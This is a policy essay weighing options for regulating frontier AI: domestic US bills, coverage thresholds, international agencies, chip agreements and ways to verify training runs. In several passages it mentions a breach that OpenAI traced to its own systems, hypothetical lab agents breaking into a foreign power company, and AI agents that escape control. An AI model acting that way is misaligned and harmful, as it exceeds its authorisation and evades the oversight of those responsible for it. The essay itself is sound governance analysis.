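Amodei published the most detailed proposal from a frontier developer on 30 November. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) sets out its five principles:

1. Developers would assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as the risks of selling it.
2. Government agencies or licensed private testers would test the most advanced models.
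3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with employee-like access.
4. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve future models.
5. The government could block the training or use of a model whose abilities had passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

The waiting period is the most unusual of these. The Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that regulators could extend it, and that Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Even if each new model did most of the work of building the next one, and that work took no time, a 60-day wait would limit the developer to about six generations a year, a 90-day wait to about four, and Anthropic's own 14-day trial to 26.

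However, the wait does not limit how much better each generation can be, and a developer could continue its research with older models in the meantime. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, told TechCrunch that the proposed pace was still "too fast". According to the progressive news site Common Dreams, he said that nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from speeding up dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, object to judging models case by case at all, because nobody knows how to measure a model's future dangers reliably. They fear that companies would continue as before, but with official approval.

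Mowshowitz supports the risk assessments but doubts that a legislature could write a requirement that a determined company couldn't easily game. He notes that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with SB 53 that is separate from the safety policy it actually uses. A regulator with the power to block training could reject an evasive report, which partly answers this objection. But the regulator would still need a way to recognise one, which is a good reason to combine the first principle with the third.

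OpenAI's June blueprint is weaker on enforcement. It would eventually require developers to submit their most capable models to CAISI, the government's testing body, for evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a launch, and a developer could release the model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. Developers would also pay for a yearly audit, protect their unreleased weights and share measurements of their progress towards recursive self-improvement. OpenAI argues that developers should remain responsible for deciding whether to release a model.

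The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress passed comprehensive rules. Unlike a test before release, this would stop the dangerous work itself. Officials would also make fewer difficult judgements about individual models. They would still have to decide when a model had surpassed people, which is hard because current models already beat most experts at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy.

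By December several members of Congress had settled on an approach between these plans. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that would create a new regulator inside the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before each release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from members of both parties, and the FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act became a bill in July, only seven weeks after its discussion draft, according to the online essay *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

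Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI, praised Amodei's essay but pointed out that the only federal bill Anthropic had promoted was an industry draft from October, which would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block models except in cases of imminent catastrophe. Amodei now promises to make his five principles one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests writing the bill that the essay describes and then asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports it.

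### The votes in Congress and the president's veto

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. They will have at least 258 of the 435 House seats (Scripps News, *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992*, 2026) and 56 of the 100 Senate seats (KSL, *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats*). These majorities let them choose which bills come to a vote, but are too small to pass a law that the president opposes. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, a tactic that lets a minority delay a vote indefinitely. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber.

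| Hurdle | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| House majority | 218 | 258 | 0 |
| Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Veto override in the House | 290 | 258 | 32 |
| Veto override in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Four Republican senators could plausibly support AI regulation. The podcaster Rob Wiblin says Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn have already led efforts to regulate AI. He also cites polling in which almost 80% of Republican voters wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slowed development. It would be much harder to find 11 senators and 32 House members willing to defy a president of their own party. Wiblin thinks this would take another incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face breach.

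The day after the election, Trump reminded reporters that he had "the power of the veto", according to Business Standard's *Democrats flex congressional majorities as Trump accepts electoral losses*. He was talking about Democratic plans in general, and he has changed his position on AI before, rejecting an order in May and then signing a shorter version within two weeks. Hashim and colleagues point out that Schiff's licensing bill would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Trump might still prefer to keep that power informal, since a statute would limit his discretion as well as the companies'.

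Congress can also act without a confrontation over the whole subject. It can attach a measure to the annual defence bill, which a president is reluctant to veto. Wiblin suggests using such a bill to pay for a larger CAISI. He also expects both parties to support better protection for model weights and tighter controls on chip exports to China. Committees can make executives testify under oath about what they are training, which needs neither 60 Senate votes nor the president's signature. But the president runs the agencies that would enforce any new law, so even if Congress overrode a veto, officials might enforce the law half-heartedly until he left office in January 2029.

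### Which developers a threshold misses

Any of these laws has to define which developers it covers. It could use the compute that went into a model, the developer's revenue or its spending on AI research and development. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, argues for using research and development spending. Developers that spent more than a certain amount would have duties covering their whole operation, including security and internal use. They argue that the compute used to train a single model is becoming a worse guide to risk, and that many dangers come from how a company behaves.

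Suppose a country sets the thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP, $500 million in revenue and $1 billion a year in AI research spending, and consider three imaginary developers.

- A large company has $60 billion in revenue and spends $15 billion on AI research. Its main model took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and it also has an unreleased model that took 5 × 10²⁵.
- A foreign state laboratory has no revenue and spends $3 billion. Its model took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.
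- A religious non-profit has no revenue and lives on a founder's fortune. It spends $600 million a year and trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At $2 an hour for each H100 chip, the final training run would cost about $167 million.

| Developer | Compute threshold | Revenue threshold | Entity-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | Covers the main model, misses the unreleased one | Covers the company | Covers the company |
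| Foreign state laboratory | Covers it on paper | Misses it | Covers it on paper |
| Religious non-profit | Covers it | Misses it | Misses it |

The revenue threshold is the worst of the three for a field in which some developers are not pursuing wealth. A regulator can use a company's revenue to judge whether it can afford to comply, but not whether it can build something dangerous. SB 53's heavier duties apply only to developers that exceed both a revenue and a compute threshold, so they would not cover the state laboratory or the non-profit. The non-profit would have only the lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents.

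The compute threshold does better here, but the non-profit is only just above it. If better methods cut its compute needs to a third, its next model would take 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and fall below the threshold. Some real frontier developers, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, probably already use only about a twentieth of the threshold.

A law could cover a developer that passed *either* the compute threshold or the spending threshold. That would cover the company's unreleased model and the non-profit. Both versions of the rule would cover the state laboratory on paper. The law could also let the regulator add a developer whose model did unusually well on tests of dangerous abilities, as the European Commission can. This would cover efficient developers such as DeepSeek, but it would give officials more discretion, and they would first have to know that the model existed.

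None of these rules would cover a non-profit that downloaded an open-weight model and removed its safeguards. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the changes use more than a third of the original training compute. Training a model to stop refusing harmful requests takes far less. A limit low enough to cover such training would also cover thousands of harmless projects. Governments do better to deal with these users through ordinary criminal law and focus regulation on whoever publishes the original weights.

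### Too few experts and too many lawmakers

A regulator needs people who can test frontier models, and the leading companies can pay them much more than it can. If developers released 40 qualifying models a year and CAISI had two teams that each needed 30 days per model, the teams could test about 24. Under the deadline rule in OpenAI's blueprint, the other 16 would go on sale without a completed evaluation. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, makes the same criticism more generally, arguing that the testing requirement has force only in proportion to CAISI's staffing.

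A law could reverse the rule and keep untested models off the market. A staff shortage would then delay useful products instead of letting dangerous ones through, and companies would have a reason to lobby for a better-funded regulator. Congress could also let CAISI pay higher salaries and hire without the usual civil service delays, as OpenAI itself recommends. Britain has shown that a government can do this by giving its AI Security Institute £100 million at the start and hiring researchers from leading developers. Licensed private testers could do some of the remaining work, as Amodei suggests.

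Conflict between states and the federal government is a legal obstacle specific to the United States. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states with "onerous" ones. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, but Congress can override (preempt) it with a federal law. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025 but dropped it.

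The best case for preemption is that the most serious dangers cross state lines, and that fifty sets of tests would waste the time of scarce experts. OpenAI wants Congress to replace state laws on frontier safety with a single national framework. A Republican and a Democrat made a similar case for the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, and argued that a law needs support from both parties to last.

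State laws are currently similar enough that a company can comply with all of them fairly easily. A weak federal law that overrode them could leave the public less protected. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would let states keep their full authority until a strong federal law takes effect. The three proposals from late 2026 all leave stronger state laws in place. Keeping those laws seems better while the president opposes binding rules, because state attorneys general can enforce them even if the White House objects.

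### Relocation and foreign rivals

A developer that dislikes a country's rules could threaten to leave, but it would usually have to give up that country's customers. Suppose a company earns a fifth of its $60 billion revenue in the EU, and complying with EU law costs it $200 million a year. Leaving would cost it $12 billion in revenue. Even if only a tenth of that were profit, the company would lose $1.2 billion to save $200 million. Such threats are sometimes credible, since Meta withheld some of its Llama models from Europe in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation. But Meta stayed in California, and Europeans lost access only to those models.

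Moving the development work abroad would be harder. American export controls apply to advanced chips that leave the United States, and to many that foreign factories make with American technology. A developer that fled an American law would still need American permission to equip its new data centres. Smaller countries have much less power of this kind. If one of them passed a strict law on its own, a developer could stop selling there.

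The objection about foreign rivals is more serious, because a Chinese developer does not need to move to escape American law. Trump has used it to argue for lighter rules. Its strength depends on how large the American lead is and how much a rule would slow American developers. Epoch AI puts the average lead at about seven months. Suppose both sides advance at the same speed today, and a new law slows the Americans by 20%. Their lead would shrink by a fifth of a month each month, so it would last 35 months. If tighter chip controls also slowed the Chinese by 10%, the lead would last almost six years.

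A complete American pause would use up the same lead in seven months, so the objection is much stronger against the Sanders–Casar plan than against a waiting period or compulsory tests. The lead may last longer than seven months, because Chinese developers learn a great deal by imitating American models and would have less to imitate during a pause. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does, at least when measured by how soon China could advance the frontier by itself.

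Amodei wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off Chinese access to data centres elsewhere and do more to stop distillation. He argues that American developers could then be more careful. These measures would also weaken his company's competitors, so they would serve his own interest as well as the public's. Tighter controls could fail. Chinese companies already get around the existing ones, and the controls give China a reason to build its own chip industry faster. They may also make Chinese officials less willing to cooperate on safety.

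A country with a lead in AI can regulate its own developers for a while without falling behind, but its lead does not make foreign developers more careful. If the main danger is that a Chinese laboratory loses control of its model, a cautious American company could reduce it only by sharing safety methods or building better defences.

### What one country can do about open weights

A government can forbid its own companies to publish the weights of dangerous AI models, though in the United States they might challenge the ban as a limit on free speech. In 1999 a federal appeals court treated the source code of an encryption program as protected speech, but it later withdrew the decision and agreed to rehear the case. No court has settled whether a model's weights, which are billions of numbers, deserve the same protection. Preventing mass deaths would be a strong reason for a narrow restriction,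 but the government would have to show that the model was dangerous.

A national government has less power over weights that someone publishes abroad. It can order cloud companies not to host the model, and prohibit its own agencies from using it, as OpenAI proposes for any frontier model that has not passed a recognised evaluation. It can also prosecute people who misuse the model. In his June order, Trump told the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. These steps would keep a dangerous model out of most ordinary businesses, but they would do little about a careful criminal with a copy on his own machines, or about anyone in a country that ignored the rules.

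Chip controls are the main way for the United States to act before a foreign developer publishes a model, because they make the next model slower and more expensive to train. They have no effect on models that are already public, and they do least to slow the developers that have come closest to the frontier with little compute. China's government could much more easily stop its own companies from publishing dangerous weights. But its published rules mostly cover services for the Chinese public and do not clearly require a company to test an open-weight model for hacking ability before foreigners download it.

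## International bodies and agreements as regulators

The Chinese government has little reason to make its companies test models for foreigners' benefit unless it gets something in return, and states usually arrange such exchanges by treaty. Premise 5 of the pessimistic argument is that no one could, in time, create an institution that reaches every developer and enforce its rules. Several researchers have designed such institutions, which differ mostly in what they offer states that would rather not join.

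International bodies rarely give orders to companies. A treaty binds the states that join it, and each state then passes laws that bind the companies on its territory. An international regulator for AI would therefore depend on governments being able to control their own developers, which the American and Chinese governments can do if they choose to.

### Inspecting data centres

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, and helps them use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency with the same two roles. It would set safety standards for frontier training and check that developers meet them, at first remotely and later by visiting data centres. It would also share research, skills and computing power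 with countries that have little of their own, which would give them a reason to join.

The agency would grow out of national rules. Each government would first require its companies to report large training runs and assess their risks. The national testing institutes would then agree on common methods, and inspections would come last. Belfield thinks this is manageable because it involves only five to ten companies and a very concentrated supply chain. Many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three manufacturers, compared with 6 to 59 for each type of equipment on the main international list of nuclear exports.

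Critics of the idea say AI is software, which inspectors cannot count like uranium. Belfield replies that training a frontier model takes enormous, visible data centres. That is a good answer for training, but not for a model whose weights are already public. Critics also say states agreed about the nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree about AI. Belfield expected tests of new models to supply evidence of the danger. There is far more evidence now, but Trump still sends mixed signals. He dismissed fears of rogue AI as a "hoax", then conceded in November 2026 that the technology "may be too super".

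A bigger problem is that an international agency could take years to set up. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA began work in 1957. If an AI agency also took four years, and training became three times as efficient each year, a capability that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $12 million when the agency opened. Belfield himself expects the full set of institutions to take "years or decades", although the national rules could start much earlier.

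### Chips in exchange for oversight

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is a bargain between unequal parties. Five states that already had nuclear weapons could keep them for the time being, but promised to pursue disarmament. The other parties promised never to acquire them and to accept inspections, and in return gained access to civilian nuclear technology.

Under Belfield's version, a Secure Chips Agreement, a state could import advanced chips only if the International AI Agency had certified its system for regulating frontier AI. Members would give each chip a unique identity, record who owned it and check a random sample. The agreement would affect developers whatever their aims, because a religious laboratory needs chips as much as a company does.

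The offer is worth most to countries without a chip industry and least to China. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they can buy under licence, because China is trying to build its own supply (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He also thinks China's chipmakers are probably many years behind. If he is right, Chinese developers might still make large concessions to get chips better than the H200.

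The journalist Sebastian Mallaby wants Washington to consider loosening export controls in exchange for a safety pact with China, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. The risk is that China could keep the chips and break the pact. Rented computing power would be a safer reward, because the supplier can cut it off. But on 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the limits on chips that Chinese customers can rent in overseas data centres.

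An agreement that froze the American lead in AI would put China in the position that India refused under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India called the treaty discriminatory, never joined, and later built nuclear weapons. China would be more likely to help enforce a chip agreement on other countries if it were one of the countries the agreement favored.

### Certifying whole countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave each government to regulate its own companies. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries and could refuse to sell those countries chips.

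Aviation already works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards, and the US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries' regulators meet them. If a regulator fails, that country's airlines cannot open new routes to the United States. This gives the airlines a reason to press their government for better regulation.

The threat of a trade ban grows as more countries join. Suppose a country earns $10 billion a year in profit from exports made with AI, and regulating its developers properly would cost it $2 billion. It would gain by seeking certification once members bought more than a fifth of those exports. A few large markets could be enough to get other countries to start joining.

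But that calculation leaves out power, and a government that thinks unrestricted AI will bring it a decisive military advantage may value staying out at far more than $10 billion. Customs officers would also struggle to enforce the ban, since companies now use AI to make so many things. And the design covers only civilian AI, so a state could relabel its laboratory as military.

The main advantage of certifying countries rather than inspecting companies is that foreign inspectors would not need to see a company's weights or training methods. Belfield treats the two approaches as ends of a spectrum. A certifier could begin by reviewing a country's laws and later ask to visit some data centres.

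### A joint laboratory

States could also replace competing projects with a shared one. Belfield proposes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together at a few heavily guarded sites. Allies would join because they could not afford such models alone, and companies would join because they need the chips. The partners would begin with a pilot project, increase its funding if it went well and then absorb the remaining projects.

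China would stay outside, at least at first, since agreements with adversaries are the last stage of the plan. In *Racing to the Precipice*'s race model, replacing several teams with two rival blocs might barely reduce the chance of disaster. That chance is 45% with five moderately hostile teams that know one another's capabilities, and 42% with two teams that consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. So the benefit depends heavily on whether a merger makes the remaining rivals more hostile.

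*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy and two co-authors, proposes making one international laboratory the only place allowed to develop advanced AI, and sharing the benefits among members. Every state would have to ban all other advanced projects, so the laboratory would need much the same treaty as a complete halt to advanced AI development would. Whoever ran the laboratory would also hold enormous power.

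### A treaty to halt superintelligence

In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone, published a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It describes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone whose chips have more combined computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Members would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer.

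The limits are very strict. The frontier model in the earlier example took 120 times the maximum, and even DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as much. A group with 16 H100 chips running at 40% of full speed would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But if training efficiency improved threefold a year, after three years a fixed limit would allow models that need 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. Members would have to keep lowering the limit or stop the research that makes training more efficient.

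The draft offers states protection from a rival's superintelligence and continued use of existing AI systems, and it lets members act against a state that keeps developing superintelligence. These terms appeal only to governments that take the danger very seriously. MIRI believes the plan would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now, but accepts that the political will does not yet exist.

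| Design | Who joins | What it may do | How it reaches developers | What it offers potential holdouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection agency | Any state, starting with allies | Set standards, inspect data centres | National law and visits to companies | Shared research, skills and computing power |
| Chip agreement | States that make or need advanced chips | Deny chips to states without proper regulation | Control of their chip supply | Access to chips |
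| Certification of countries | Any state with civilian AI | Review national regulation | National law alone | Access to members' markets |
| Allied laboratory | The United States, its allies and companies | Train frontier models | Brings them into the project | A share in the models |
| Halt treaty | The United States and China first, then others | Ban large training runs and some research | National law and control of chips | A halt by rivals, and pressure on states that refuse |

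### What the United Nations and the national institutes do

No existing body has any of these powers. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first full meeting took place in Geneva in July 2026. The panel's 40 experts summarise the evidence without recommending policies, and the Dialogue lets governments compare their approaches. Neither can bind a state or a company, and both leave out military AI. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members.

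The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, founded in 2024, is more technical. Its members include the American, British, Japanese and EU testing bodies, which have run joint tests. China is not a member, so no government in the network has authority over Chinese frontier developers. China has proposed its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, as the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) notes. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is a binding treaty, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no limits on training.

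National preparations are also uneven. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found most stronger on institutions than on technical testing, verification (checking that others keep to agreed limits) or accountability. Fewer than 30% (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses. An international agency that relied on national reports would therefore have little information.

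The 2026 report is also mild evidence that experts in different countries can agree. Academics from a Chinese university and a British university led the project, and its contributors include people from Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and MiniMax. It recommends comparable safety tests, coordinated verification and joint responses to incidents. However, it states that it does not represent any contributor's official position, and it excludes military AI, the area where agreement would be hardest.

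### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China first held formal talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, after Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed the previous November that their experts should meet. The talks achieved little. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* attributes this to a mismatch between the delegations. The Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese side included political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation moved on to trade and politics. However, China's delegation also included its science and industry ministries, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024).

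The current talks came out of Trump's visit to China in May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face breach. Both governments were worried about terrorists and criminals misusing AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, expected the talks to start with basic definitions, such as what counts as a frontier model (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*).

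Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, lead the dialogue as part of their trade talks. They held a first session in September, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). At a summit in Washington that month, Trump and Xi confirmed the dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House said both leaders would use the term "super intelligence" (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)), but China's state news agency used "artificial intelligence" in its announcement (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)).

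The channel is modest but could be valuable. If agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company, the Chinese government would be as unsure whose they were as Hugging Face was in July, and might reasonably suspect the US government. A quick warning could prevent retaliation, as the hotline that the US and the Soviet Union set up in 1963 was meant to do. But the US government would first have to know about the attack, and OpenAI took a week after the July attack ended to trace it to its own systems. The channel would work much better if both countries required developers to report incidents to the government immediately.

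Before Trump's November trip to Shenzhen, Bessent set out the broader aims of preventing misunderstandings, sharing good ways to test advanced models and keeping human judgement in control (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). He has also suggested protocols for AI agents that escape control, and for keeping cyber and biological weapons capabilities from non-state actors (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). These are sensible places to begin because neither country gains if a third party acquires such weapons.

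After the Shenzhen talks, Bessent said in a television interview that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. In 2024, Biden and Xi made a narrower commitment to human control over the use of nuclear weapons, which the White House published at the time. The new agreement would be easier to deny later because it is recorded only in Bessent's interview.

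Trump then told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", but did not say what they would be or when negotiations would start (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). Even the announcement was a significant change for a president who had argued that regulation would help China win. But Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. His two positions are compatible if he would accept a deal with Xi but not a body with many members.

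China says it wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, though it also takes part in bilateral talks with the United States. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, complains that China has let the United States shape much of the discussion by not publishing a clear agenda. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues that when either country seeks safety through technological superiority, both become less secure. She proposes that the two countries exchange information on incidents and test methods, according to aisafetychina's *China US launch AI dialogue*.

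### "Pacing the frontier"

Some of the pressure for an agreement comes from the industry. Amodei's September essay links to the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* and gives its own goal the same name. The essay proposes three steps, each with government help. First, governments would require every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators. Second, they would give companies in democratic countries the legal support they need to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible".

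Amodei says the steps need not happen strictly in that order. All five leading companies are American, so starting with the democracies in the first two steps could slow the frontier without China's consent. He also wants tighter chip controls, which would preserve the American lead while those companies slowed down. Triolo doubts that the two policies are compatible. He argues that publicly attributing China's progress to loopholes and illicit copying "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier".

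The Cold War offers some support for each view. The United States negotiated arms limits with the Soviet Union while it and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc, so rivalry doesn't rule out agreement. But the Soviet Union didn't need American exports to build its missiles, whereas Chinese developers want American chips, so the export controls are themselves something to bargain over.

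### The case for deadlock

Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that binding cooperation is close to impossible under current conditions. The United States can already regulate its own companies, so it has no incentive to constrain them by treaty. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to secret weights and training processes. Countries without frontier developers care more about getting access to AI than about restraining it. The UN works by consensus, which tends to produce weak texts, and it cannot override a powerful state that refuses to cooperate.

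Chatham House also thinks regulators cannot match developers' spending. Britain's initial £100 million for its testing institute, spread over two years, is less than the major developers spend in a week. Governments also increasingly disagree about basic facts, so they would struggle to agree on the size of a risk or on whether someone had broken a rule. On this view, a durable system will probably come only after a crisis has made doing nothing worse than cooperating.

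The argument about China is strong against any treaty that requires inspectors to see a model's weights, but weaker against certification of countries or checks that show whether chips are running a large training job without revealing its contents. The argument about American incentives is incomplete because Washington can slow OpenAI by itself but needs an agreement to get DeepSeek to slow down too.

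The spending comparison also exaggerates the problem, because a regulator doesn't have to train models. If it had a team the size of METR's at Anthropic for each of ten developers, it would need 60 people, and even 600 would be a small agency. Pay and access are the harder problems, and money alone would not secure access.

Events in 2026 partly support Chatham House. The Hugging Face breach added urgency to US–China talks that were already under way, and the incident channel followed in September. So far, the results are closer to the deadlock Chatham House predicted than to a treaty. Neither government has publicly accepted a limit on training, publishing or using a frontier model.

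### How much depends on the number of developers

The ten or so frontier developers are all in the United States or China, so an agreement between those two governments could bind them without waiting for all 193 UN member states. If each signatory has a 95% chance of ratifying, as assumed earlier, a treaty that needs two ratifications has a 90% chance of taking effect, compared with 60% for the one that needs ten.

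The argument weakens as more countries become able to build dangerous models. At the rates of efficiency improvement assumed earlier, matching a model that costs $1 billion today would cost developers in other countries only $100 million in about two years, or in a little over one at the faster rate. The agreement could delay this by stopping American and Chinese companies from publishing the weights of comparable models.

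Limits on publishing open-weight models would probably hurt China more than the United States, because Chinese companies publish most of the leading ones and use them to win customers abroad. Brookings lists open models, chip controls and China's access to American models among the issues the two governments still have to settle. As part of a bargain, China might agree not to publish models above a certain level of danger in exchange for supervised access to American ones.

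Other countries would matter sooner under an agreement that relied on controlling chips, because essential suppliers are in the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan. China claims Taiwan, which has no seat at the UN. Negotiators would have to include these suppliers without forcing Beijing to treat Taiwan as a state, perhaps by leaving the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC to American export controls.

The two governments could also extend their rules to all other countries through the UN Security Council, which can bind all member states if nine of its 15 members agree and none of the five permanent members uses its veto. In 2004 it ordered every state to pass laws against terrorists acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution could require every state to control large training runs or the publication of dangerous weights. Russia, Britain and France would have to refrain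 from vetoing it, but creating the legal duty would not require a new institution.

The deadlock argument depends much less on how many developers there are. Even if the United States and China had only one each, either government could refuse to sign an agreement. Having few developers makes an agreement easier to design and cheaper to run, but doesn't make Trump or Xi want one. Their reluctance comes partly from the fear that the other side would cheat. Having few developers would ease that fear, because each government would have only about five foreign developers to watch.

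## Whether an agreement could be checked and enforced

A government with only five foreign developers to watch would still worry if one of them could train a model in secret. The second half of premise 5 is that no one could enforce an agreement's rules in time. Enforcement means noticing a violation and then stopping it.

Most proposals for verification concentrate on chips because, unlike ideas, they can be counted. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the work into three jobs: making sure that chips in known data centres are not used for anything forbidden, sending every new chip to such a data centre, and finding the chips that are elsewhere. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, yet the eight proposals they reviewed focus most on known data centres.

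| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and location checks | Where new chips go, and whether they move | Older chips, and what any chip computes | Partly in use |
| Inspectors in data centres | Missing chips, tampering, machines that should be off | Sites that nobody declared | Familiar from arms control, but no AI treaty provides for them |
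| Records of computing work | False accounts of a training run | Work that nobody recorded | Research |
| Network taps and power sensors | Work that doesn't match the records | Sites without the devices | Research |
| Satellites and electricity records | Large data centres | Small or well-disguised ones | In use |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that staff reveal | Violations by loyal or frightened staff | Ready to start |
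| Mechanisms built into chips | What a chip runs | Older chips, and perhaps skilled tampering | Some security features exist, but most of the checks are research |

### Checking a known data centre

An inspector in a data centre can count the chips, install tamper-proof cameras and confirm that a machine is off. It is much harder to tell what a running chip is computing, especially if the developer won't let outsiders see its weights or training methods.

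One solution is to have inspectors check a sample of the developer's training records. The developer would regularly save a copy of the weights, along with the code and data it had used since the previous copy. Inspectors would pick some of these intervals at random and repeat the training on a small group of computers that both sides trusted. Those computers would report only whether the results matched, so the inspectors would never see the weights. If a run had 100 intervals and the developer had falsified 20, repeating ten would expose at least one false record about 90% of the time. If it had falsified only one, the chance would be 10%.

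A developer could also leave work out of its records, so inspectors would compare the recorded work with what the chips could have done. Suppose a data centre can perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days and its records account for 7 × 10²⁵. The remaining 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP is three times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Power meters could show whether the chips were idle for the rest of the time. Network taps, which copy the traffic between chips, could show whether that traffic fits the declared work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping AI chips away from other computers that use a lot of power, which would make the power readings harder to interpret, and from sensitive military sites, where an inspection could reveal secrets.

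Designers could also build chips that keep a secure log of their work or refuse to run without a valid licence. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests using such chips to confirm how much compute and data a training run used, then matching every public model to a confirmed run. A public model without a match would reveal a violation, but the method would not detect models that developers kept secret, and it cannot cover data centres with ordinary chips.

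In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper for the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) drew on 18 expert interviews to judge how close such methods are to working. They conclude that governments could start whistleblower programmes and staff interviews with little preparation, and that intelligence agencies could help too. Developers could probably get around the built-in features, taps and sensors until engineers solve several problems, such as detecting code written to fool the repeated calculations.

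Baker and colleagues think that these six methods could eventually give largely independent evidence. If each had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, the violation would escape all six less than 2% of the time. But a tap in a declared data centre can't detect activity at an undeclared one. If the secret site also used older chips, only whistleblowers, interviews and spies would be left, and the chance of escape would rise to 12.5%. It would be higher still in a country whose secret police could intimidate all the witnesses at once.

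### Following chips from the factory

A chip register would record each chip's owner and location from the day it left the factory. Few companies make advanced chips, so governments could monitor new production fairly easily or, as a last resort, stop it.

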